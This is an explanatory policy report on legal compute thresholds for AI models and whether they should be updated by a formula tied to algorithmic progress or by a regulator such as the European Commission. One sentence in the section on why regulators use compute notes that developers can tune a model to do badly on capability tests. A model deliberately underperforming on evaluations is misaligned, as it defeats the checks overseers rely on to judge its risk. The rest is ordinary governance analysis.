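# Updating AI compute thresholds: automatic indexing to algorithmic progress or negotiated change

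## How compute thresholds work and why algorithmic progress weakens them

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a legal duty, presumption or ban applies. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. In 2024, the strongest models on the market were above the EU threshold and just below the states' threshold. Researchers have since kept finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. The dispute is over who or what should update the threshold.

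### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures work done, while chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 4,000 chips for three months. Real runs take longer because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

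A developer can also work out the figure without looking at any chips. For the usual kind of language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The six comes from the arithmetic of a single token. Passing it through the model costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations, and working out how to correct each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again. Take a hypothetical model with 140 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens of text: 6 × (1.4 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) comes to 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, a hair above the EU's line. With half a trillion fewer tokens it would fall below.

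The rule reproduces one of the European Commission's own examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the Commission's figure as 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. Under the same guidelines, a developer may instead estimate compute from chip usage, and either estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The compute behind leading models has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so even a 30% error amounts to only about two months of growth.

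Deciding which operations to count is harder. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. The EU's rules also count fine-tuning, along with the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the first large run, known as pre-training. They reported that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute used in pre-training, and said that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would overwhelm developers and regulators. The second reason still holds, but the first is weaker now that developers put much more effort into what follows pre-training.

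### What the number is for

Regulators are interested in training compute because it correlates with capability. Experiments have found that a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these links is tight, as Heim and Koessler concede, and they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Capability can also arrive in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely add or multiply, and that the ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

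Regulators use compute, despite its crudeness, mostly because it is available early and inexpensive to measure. Large training runs are expensive enough that developers budget the compute before they start, so a regulator can learn the figure before the model exists. Capability tests need a model to test, and a developer can tune the model to do badly on them. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. The expense of large training runs also keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic rental prices.

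They conclude that a threshold should work as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then be used to decide what precautions each one needs. EU law already uses a similar filter for online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users. Such a filter can apply before training is finished. California's definition covers a developer who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold.

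The consequences of crossing a compute threshold vary by jurisdiction. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

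The American figure goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a reporting duty at 10^26 operations and which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The states then took up the number:

- **California.** The law has applied since 1 January 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) records. Developers above the line must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, and those with revenues over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.
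- **New York.** The RAISE Act has the same 10^26 definition, set out in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. From 1 January 2027 it will trigger disclosures, published risk-management documents and incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.
- **Illinois.** The governor signed a law with the same number in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out its requirement of a yearly independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start only a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

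Some proposals for international agreements would use the compute threshold as a limit on training itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one by Ramiah and colleagues for tamper-proof caps that would halt a chip once it reached a set number of FLOP. A misplaced limit would stop harmless work or let dangerous work proceed lawfully, with no second stage to correct the mistake. Errors are less serious when the threshold only filters models for further scrutiny. A harmless model then faces some needless paperwork, and a regulator may still order an evaluation of a risky model that the filter missed.

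### How better algorithms move the line

For a given training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, so the measure is hard to cheat. Algorithmic progress is any improvement to the method, such as a better model design or more efficient use of data, that lets a model reach a given performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the recent example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but which scores higher on a range of tests.

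The halving time is the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. If a certain performance takes C FLOP today and the halving time is h months, then after t months it takes

C × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose the halving time is eight months. After two years, the compute requirement has halved three times and fallen to an eighth, so a model that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start needs only 1.25 × 10^24. A developer could then match a model that was once exactly at the EU's threshold while using far too little compute to trigger the presumption.

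Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A run of 10^25 FLOP made two years after that date has an effective compute of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, because a developer using the older algorithms would have needed eight times as many operations to match its performance. The level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to therefore rises over time, even though the law stays the same. The effective compute figure always depends on how performance is measured, which can be by loss or by the score on a particular test.

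Eight months is a reasonable figure to calculate with, though not a settled one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives nine months for both language models and image classifiers. Bengio and colleagues report a wider range, with efficiency improving two- to sixfold a year. The spread matters a good deal once it has compounded for two years:

| Halving time | Gain in efficiency per year | Compute that matches the original 10^25 FLOP after two years |
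|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 4.6 months | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 |

The slowest and fastest rows differ by a factor of nine. Even in the slowest row, the threshold ends up four times too high for the capability it originally marked. This is already a concern because the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so its threshold has been in place for more than two years.

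Falling hardware prices, often mentioned alongside algorithmic progress, let more people afford a given amount of compute but don't change how capable a model that compute can train. At an eight-month halving time, algorithmic progress alone cuts the cost of the $7 million training run to under $900,000 in two years. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, which would lower the cost further, to about $450,000. At that price the number of possible developers is much larger, and few of them resemble the companies that legislators had in mind.

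Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues put the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, and judge that the biggest had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the time they wrote. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore becomes too high to catch the capability it once marked and too low to single out the frontier, meaning the most capable models or largest training runs of the day. The first problem requires a lower threshold and the second a higher one, so anyone updating it has to choose which to fix.

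### What else loosens the link

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". With very little compute, the student gains abilities that the teacher needed a great deal of compute to learn. Bengio and colleagues mention work that needed as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to fine-tune a highly capable one. Distillation can't push the frontier forward because it needs an existing teacher, but it can spread frontier abilities to models whose own training compute looks modest. A counting rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but the regulator would then have to identify the teacher model.

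Post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, has a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet in 2024 fine-tuning typically added only about 1% to the compute count, so including post-training in the total, as California and the EU do, counts the compute used but doesn't measure the capability gained. Heim and Koessler expected these gains to have a ceiling, with pre-training still determining most of what a model can do. They may still be right, but by early 2026 Bengio and colleagues were finding that improvements came increasingly from post-training and from compute used when the model is run.

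The computation a model uses to answer a question doesn't enter the count at all. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science when they have more computation for those steps. Developers call this inference scaling. A model's capability can therefore vary with how much computation its user is willing to use on an answer, even though its recorded training compute stays the same.

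Ordinary algorithmic progress accumulates across the whole field as training methods improve, at a rate researchers can at least try to estimate. But how much a particular model gains from distillation, post-training or long reasoning depends on how its developer and users choose to use them, so a formula with a single rate for the field will fit some models badly.

### Three ways to change the number

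Automatic indexing adjusts the threshold using a published measure of algorithmic progress and a formula that lawmakers or states have agreed in advance. Alternatively, a regulator can decide when and by how much to change the threshold. The EU, for example, empowers the Commission to amend its threshold through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. Under renegotiation, the threshold changes only when the states bound by it agree to each change.

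How thresholds are updated would matter more if AI chips enforced them. Today developers count their own operations and decide whether to comply. Under a chip-enforced rule, protected hardware and firmware would apply the limit. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a second processor inside a tamper-proof casing monitors the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. No working version of such on-chip metering exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and a further four years before enough of the chips would be in use. If the chips are deployed, changing a threshold will require sending new instructions to every one of them, and each chip will need a way to check that the instructions come from an authorized source.

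## The case for adjusting thresholds by formula

Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed value, which a regulator revises, from a dynamic value, which moves by a rule. The EU and President Biden's executive order both chose fixed values. As examples of a dynamic value, Heim and Koessler give a threshold tied to the largest training run at any given time and one set at a tenth of that run's compute. They would still let regulators step in, for instance when people learn more about which models are risky. Both approaches therefore leave room for judgement, and the practical difference is that a dynamic value keeps moving when nobody acts.

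### Three designs

The most direct design divides the threshold by a published index of algorithmic efficiency. The index starts at 1 on a base date. If the same performance later takes a third of the compute, the index stands at 3. With T₀ for the original threshold and Eₙ for the index after n years,

threshold in year n = T₀ / Eₙ

As long as the index is accurate, the threshold keeps marking the same capability, at a smaller and smaller number of operations.

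A frontier-based threshold ignores efficiency and follows the largest training runs:

threshold in year n = k × Fₙ

Here Fₙ is the compute of the largest known run and k is a fraction, such as one tenth. The rule then covers developers whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the leader's, which keeps the group small. But a single run can raise the threshold for everybody. If one company trains a model with twenty times the compute of its nearest rival, every rival drops out of scope, although their models are no less capable than before. Drafters could use the third-largest run instead, so that one outlier would matter less. They would also need to decide what counts as "known", since a developer may keep its largest run secret.

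The remaining design leaves the threshold alone and adjusts the developer's figure. A model with training compute C is in scope if its effective compute exceeds the original number:

C × E > T₀

If E is an index for the whole field, this formula is equivalent to the first, because dividing both sides by E gives C > T₀ / E. The two give different results only when regulators estimate E separately for each developer. Regulators would first estimate how much compute standard methods need to reach a capability they consider risky. A company using standard methods would report when it exceeded that amount, and a company with better methods would report when it reached the same capability with less compute.

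Suppose the field's index is 3, but one company has unpublished methods that make it six times as efficient as developers were on the base date. It trains a model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The model's effective compute is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the field's index, which is under a 10^25 threshold, but 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the company's own efficiency, which is over it.

An individual measure would catch that company, but it has serious drawbacks. Heim and Koessler say that a model's effective compute depends on its performance, so nobody can know the figure reliably before training. Researchers also disagree about which performance measure to use and whether to apply it before or after fine-tuning. Outsiders may need proprietary information to check the figure, and publishing it could show rivals how far a company's algorithms have advanced. Heim and Koessler therefore advised regulators not to use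 effective compute for now, though they thought it suitable for use inside companies, for example to decide when a model in training is due for a safety check. A field-wide index avoids some of these problems because researchers can estimate it from models whose details are public, but it will miss any advances that the leading companies keep secret.

### Two years of updates

In this example, the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and is updated annually, and efficiency triples each year. The second row of the table adds a cap, so the threshold can't fall by more than half in one update. The third row instead sets the threshold at one tenth of the largest run, which is assumed to start at 10^27 FLOP and grow fivefold a year.

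| Rule | At the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency index | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Efficiency index, capped at a factor of two a year | 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| One tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP starts out of scope under all three rules. After two updates, the uncapped index covers it and the capped index still does not. The frontier rule has raised its threshold so much that even a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would be out of scope. The index and frontier thresholds started a factor of ten apart and ended more than a factor of 2,000 apart, but the calculation doesn't show which of the two the law should follow.

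The table doesn't show that the cap makes the threshold lag behind algorithmic progress. After two years, developers are nine times as efficient as they were on the base date, so a run at the capped threshold of 2.5 × 10^24 has an effective compute of 2.25 × 10^25, or 2.25 times the original threshold. Without any adjustment, a run at the threshold would have nine times the original effective compute.

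### What drafters have to decide

The **base date** sets which year's methods count as normal, and later adjustments don't correct a mistake in it. For example, legislators might choose 10^25 based on the models of the day, in a law that takes effect a year later. If the index starts only when the law does, it misses the progress made during that year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the threshold will be three times too high on the first day and will stay that way, however accurate the later measurements are.

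An indexed threshold lags behind algorithmic progress because measuring takes time and developers need notice. If researchers measure efficiency up to the end of June and the new threshold applies from January, methods will have improved by another factor of 1.7 by the time it takes effect. By the following December, just before the next update, that factor will have grown to 5.2. Quarterly updates with the same six-month lag would keep it below 2.3. Drafters could instead project the latest rate forward to the middle of the coming year, which would remove most of the average error but make the law depend on a forecast.

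Lowering the threshold, for example from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24, could also suddenly bring in models that have been on sale for a year. The tidiest solution is to apply the threshold in force on the day training starts, so that developers know whether a model will be covered before they pay to train it. But older models would then stay exempt even if a new model with the same capabilities would be covered.

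Averaging estimates of progress over several years would smooth changes to the threshold. Yearly estimates are noisy, and a breakthrough or a change of benchmark could make one year look very different from the next. If measured gains were 2, 6 and 2.25 times in three successive years, a formula that used each year's estimate alone would cut the threshold in the second year to a sixth of its previous level. A formula that used the geometric mean of the three, which is 3, would cut it to a third. However, averaging also delays the response if progress really has accelerated.

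A formula can include a cap, which limits how much the threshold changes in one update, and a floor, which limits how low it can go. Without a floor, a 10^25 threshold falling threefold a year drops below 10^23 in a little over four years. At Heim and Koessler's prices for 2024, that much computing costs about $70,000, which a university group or a small start-up could afford. They describe a dilemma in which a threshold low enough to keep covering models of the same capability also covers many more developers, and somebody has to supervise them.

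Their analysis gives a reason for caps besides caution about bad data. They treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because a given capability may become less risky as society gets better at coping with it, for example if defenders in cybersecurity gain more from AI than attackers do. A threshold that falls more slowly than the index would allow for some of that adaptation.

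Drafters must also specify what happens to the part of a change that the cap blocks. In the example above, suppose efficiency grows only 1.5-fold in the third year. If the blocked part is lost, the threshold falls from 2.5 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^24. If it carries over, the threshold keeps halving each year, to 1.25 × 10^24 in the third, until it catches up with the index. Carry-over therefore spreads a large adjustment over several years, while losing the blocked part leaves the threshold permanently too high after every year of fast progress.

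A review clause requires someone to re-examine the formula after a set time, and an expiry clause ends the formula unless legislators renew it. With either clause, the law needs a default. When a formula expires, the threshold might stay at its last value or return to the original one, and after two years in the uncapped example those values differ by a factor of nine. The law also needs a default for any year in which the responsible body fails to publish the index.

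### Why agree on the rule in advance

Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. If a regulator needs eighteen months to gather evidence, consult the industry and issue a new number, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a threshold that was correct at the start will be 5.2 times too high by the end. Heim and Koessler thought officials should examine whether a threshold needs changing at least every couple of months. Few agencies could run a full rulemaking that often, but recalculating a threshold from a published index is trivial.

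A formula also makes it easier for developers to plan. A company planning a training run two years ahead can't know what a future official will decide, but under an index capped at a factor of two a year, it knows the threshold won't fall below a quarter of today's, which is enough to budget for compliance. The frontier rule helps much less with planning, because the threshold depends on what rivals are training, which they may not have announced.

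When a regulator proposes a new number, each company can see whether its next model would fall above or below it, so it has good reason to lobby for a number that suits it. A formula's effect on each company is harder to predict, because nobody knows whose models will be near the threshold in five years. Companies would still lobby over the formula and over how researchers calculate the index, but they would have one large argument at the beginning and smaller technical ones later, instead of a new political fight at every update.

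In a treaty between states, a formula changes which side needs the other's consent. Suppose two states are bound by a fixed threshold that they can change only by agreement. Algorithmic progress loosens the limit every year, so the state that prefers a loose limit can get one by doing nothing. Each time the other state wants to restore the original strictness, the first can demand something in return, perhaps access to chips or a trade concession. If the treaty includes an efficiency index, the threshold tightens without a new vote, and the state that wants it looser needs the other's consent. Either state can still gain leverage by threatening to leave, but neither can demand concessions for agreeing to routine updates. This is probably the best reason to put a formula into a treaty.

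### Mistakes that compound

The main objection to a formula is that if its drafters get the rate of progress wrong, the error grows every year. Suppose they expect efficiency to triple every year and write that rate into the law, but it only doubles. After three years the formula has divided the threshold by 27 instead of 8, which makes it 3.4 times too low, and each further year multiplies the error by another 1.5. Developers of harmless models then have to file unnecessary reports or, if the threshold triggers a ban, stop work they could have done safely.

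A fixed threshold has the same defect, though, because it is equivalent to a formula that assumes no progress. If efficiency doubles annually, it ends up eight times too high after the same three years. If the aim is to keep marking the same capability, and errors in either direction count equally, a formula with a threefold annual rate does better than a fixed threshold whenever the true rate is above about 1.7-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues' range for actual progress starts at twofold, so the formula does better throughout that range, even if its rate is a rough guess. Errors don't always count equally, however. Under a ban, a threshold that is far too low could be much worse than one that is equally far too high, or the reverse, depending on how dangerous the models are.

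Capping the annual adjustment limits the damage if the formula is wrong. If the threshold can fall by at most a factor of two a year and is reviewed after two years, the formula can't take it below a quarter of its starting value. If algorithmic progress stopped on the first day, the threshold would be four times too low at the review. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the top of the reported range, the capped threshold would be nine times too high, compared with 36 times for a fixed one.

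A mistake about what to measure is harder to contain. If most of the improvement came from later stages, an index based on pre-training alone would keep showing modest gains, and each update would stay well within its cap. Only people looking at progress across all stages could spot the problem, so a formula needs a review clause even when its numbers look reasonable. Reviews bring back some of the lobbying that the formula was supposed to avoid, and how much depends on what happens when reviewers don't agree. Opponents gain nothing by blocking a review if the formula continues until reviewers agree to change it, but if it expires unless everyone renews it, any party that dislikes it can end it by refusing to renew. Review without automatic expiry therefore keeps more of the formula's advantages, but makes a bad formula harder to remove.

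### Rules that moved by themselves

US regulators have already tried formulas of this kind. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. Among other things, it restricted the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

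The bureau saw little point in guarding a closed model that was weaker than something already free to download, because a hostile government would have no reason to steal it. It therefore let the threshold rise with the best open-weight model. In effect,

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N

where N is the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on a range of widely used benchmarks. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the formula probably had no effect at first. It would have mattered once open models became good enough to push N past that number.

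N could only go up. The bureau specified in the rule that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose a new open-weight model would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, so the threshold rises to that level. A year later, better methods can match the model with 10^26 operations, but the threshold stays at 3 × 10^26. A company using those methods could then train a considerably stronger closed model just below the threshold and export it without a licence. The bureau accepted that gap to give exporters certainty that a model exempt one day wouldn't need a licence the next. An efficiency index, by contrast, lowers the threshold as methods improve.

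The formula also depended on officials for its input. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could publish opinions on the value of N. Exporters could rely on those opinions or on guidance from the bureau, or ask the bureau to classify their model. The rule fixed how new open models would change the threshold, but someone still had to choose the benchmarks and make the estimate.

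For chips, the same rule used a timetable. Data-centre companies that met American security conditions could install a growing amount of computing power in each country outside a group of close allies. The allowance, in units of total processing performance, rose eightfold, from 633 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security based these figures on a forecast of growth in the largest computing clusters, and aimed to keep the allowances about twelve months behind what the most advanced models would need. It published three years of figures to give the industry predictability, set none beyond 2027 and planned to review later allowances annually. A timetable needs no index and avoids quarterly arguments, but if the forecast is wrong, the allowances stay wrong until someone revises them.

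The Trump administration abandoned the rule shortly before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, so none of this was tested. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the responsible under secretary told officials not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau also promised a formal rescission and a replacement. In the same week, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, submitted its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The institute listed algorithmic progress among the factors that future updates should consider, and asked for changes in how the rule defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones.

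California came close to adopting an effective-compute test a year earlier. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and hire auditors. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes an early version that covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as well as any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second condition is the C × E > T₀ formula in words, with 2024 as the base date. Legislators then dropped that condition and covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and whose computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers no longer had to predict capability, but the bill also stopped accounting for better algorithms. thezvi thought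 the change severely weakened the bill.

A formula would have raised the new dollar figure each year from January 2026 in line with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. The state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, and 10^26 would have stayed in force until it did. But Inside Global Tech noted that the agency had no power over the dollar figure. A California Assembly committee analysis presented this as a reassurance to smaller developers, since only new legislation could alter the $100 million threshold.

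Inflation would have raised the bill's $100 million cost threshold slowly, to about $106 million after two years at 3%. Falling computing prices would have raised the amount of compute needed to reach that threshold much faster. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the same sum would buy 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP after one doubling. Because a model had to pass both the compute and cost tests to be in scope, the effective threshold in FLOP would have risen too. Better algorithms were also making each FLOP more productive, so increasingly capable models would have fallen outside the bill's scope.

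Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, before the indexing could begin. The legislature had been willing to let a formula adjust the bill's dollar amounts because a state department already published a price index every year. No comparable official statistic existed for algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler imagined that a standard measure of effective compute, built from an agreed basket of benchmarks, might eventually become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but by 2024 researchers had published only a few papers on how fast algorithms were improving.

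## The case for leaving updates to a regulator, as the EU AI Act does

A regulator can update a compute threshold without waiting for an official index of algorithmic efficiency. Its staff can weigh several uncertain estimates, look at what recent models can do, work out how many companies they can supervise, and then choose a number. The EU AI Act gives this job to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

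### The Commission's power

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The paragraph mentions two developments that could make a change necessary, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so the legislators knew the number would become outdated. But they set no date, method or maximum change, and they left the Commission to judge when a change is necessary. They also did not specify whether reflecting the state of the art means lowering the number or raising it, which is now in dispute. The same paragraph lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, so it could supplement the compute threshold instead of changing it.

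The Commission would make the change through a delegated act. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators can let the Commission amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. The basic political choices stay with the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council. Moving the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 probably fits within that limit, because the legislators named the threshold in the delegation and because crossing it creates only a presumption that a provider can contest. The Commission couldn't use the same power to abolish the systemic-risk category or to turn a duty to notify into a ban. If a law banned training above a threshold, the threshold would determine which training is legal, and it would be much harder to call it non-essential.

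The European Commission's *Article 97*, the official text of the provision on delegated acts, sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission prepares a draft and consults experts designated by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months, and together they can end it early by telling the Commission that they won't object.
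4. If neither has objected by the end of the period, the act enters into force.

An objection needs a majority of all Parliament's members or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so two or three states can't block an act alone. Parliament and the Council can't rewrite the act. If either objects, the existing threshold stays and the Commission has to start again.

The delegation lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, so by about November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Either institution can also revoke it at any time, though acts already in force would remain valid.

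### How long a change takes

Article 97 limits only the time for objections. The time needed to prepare an update depends on the evidence, the consultations and the Commission's other priorities. The table shows how far algorithms would improve before the new threshold applied, for three assumed preparation times and an eight-month halving time.

| Course of events | Preparation | Objection period | Total | Gain in efficiency by then |
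|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with both institutions agreeing early | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 1.4 times |
| Ordinary | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.2 times |
| Slow, with an extended objection period | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 4.8 times |

An ordinary revision would therefore take slightly longer than the compute requirement takes to halve. That is awkward but manageable. If the Commission expects the procedure to take nine months, it can choose the number it thinks will be right on the day the act takes effect. How often it starts the procedure matters much more. With one revision every four years, algorithmic efficiency would grow 64-fold between changes.

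*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends a review every six months. Outside experts, including Heim, wrote the study, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre published it. Each review would consider how many models the threshold captured, how much more capable recent models were and what researchers knew about algorithmic efficiency. The Commission would struggle to change the threshold at every review, because it would often be drafting the next amendment before the last one had taken effect. A realistic schedule might be two reviews a year and at most one amendment.

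Developers need some notice as well. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical large training run takes two to six months, and they want regulators to publish non-binding projections of future thresholds. A company could then plan a run without fearing that the rules would change mid-run. Erben and colleagues also suggest a minimum period between ordinary updates, but would allow emergency changes after an unexpected breakthrough.

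### Exceptions for individual models

The Commission can also deal with a single model without changing the threshold, so an outdated threshold does less harm than it would in a law that relied on the number alone.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b). It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market because of its reach. An index for the whole field would probably miss a 10^24 FLOP model distilled from a leading system, but the Commission could designate it based on its test results.

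Finding such a model is difficult. According to the European Commission, providers of models below the threshold aren't expected to notify it unless it has already designated their model. A scientific panel of independent experts may help. It advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can send a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that a model may meet the conditions for systemic risk or pose a concrete risk in the EU. The Commission then decides whether to act. It designates models one at a time, so designation suits a few surprising cases better than a large class of models that the threshold no longer covers.

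Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may then seek an exemption by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, for instance by showing that its results fall short of those of the most advanced models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the provider bears the burden of proof and that the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider generally can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission assesses whether the model would present systemic risks without them.

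The extra obligations apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the obligations end on that date. If it rejects them, the model counts as having had systemic risk since it met the statutory conditions, so a provider gains nothing by delaying compliance until the decision.

These exceptions do little to keep the law covering the capability that 10^25 FLOP marked at the start. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Suppose a developer in 2026 matches the best model of 2024 with a tenth of the compute. The new model is below 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption doesn't apply. It may also be well behind the best models of 2026, in which case the Commission would struggle to designate it on capability, although it could still cite the model's reach.

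### No change by December 2026

In February 2025, before the rules for general-purpose models applied, Bertuzzi reported in *Inside the EU’s headache to designate AI models ‘with systemic risk’* (2025) that officials had begun to look for other ways to identify models with systemic risk. Reinforcement learning and more efficient training were already undermining the compute threshold.

That July, the Commission was preparing to brief member states on 18 September about its plans for the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, accepted compute as an imperfect proxy for now but asked for an alternative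 based on capabilities. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, mainly because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The Act's official consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 in Article 51. The Commission appears not to have published a draft act to change it since then, so the original threshold remains in force in December 2026.

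Legislators also had a chance to change the number themselves when they amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. Raposo, a critic who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought Brussels more time.

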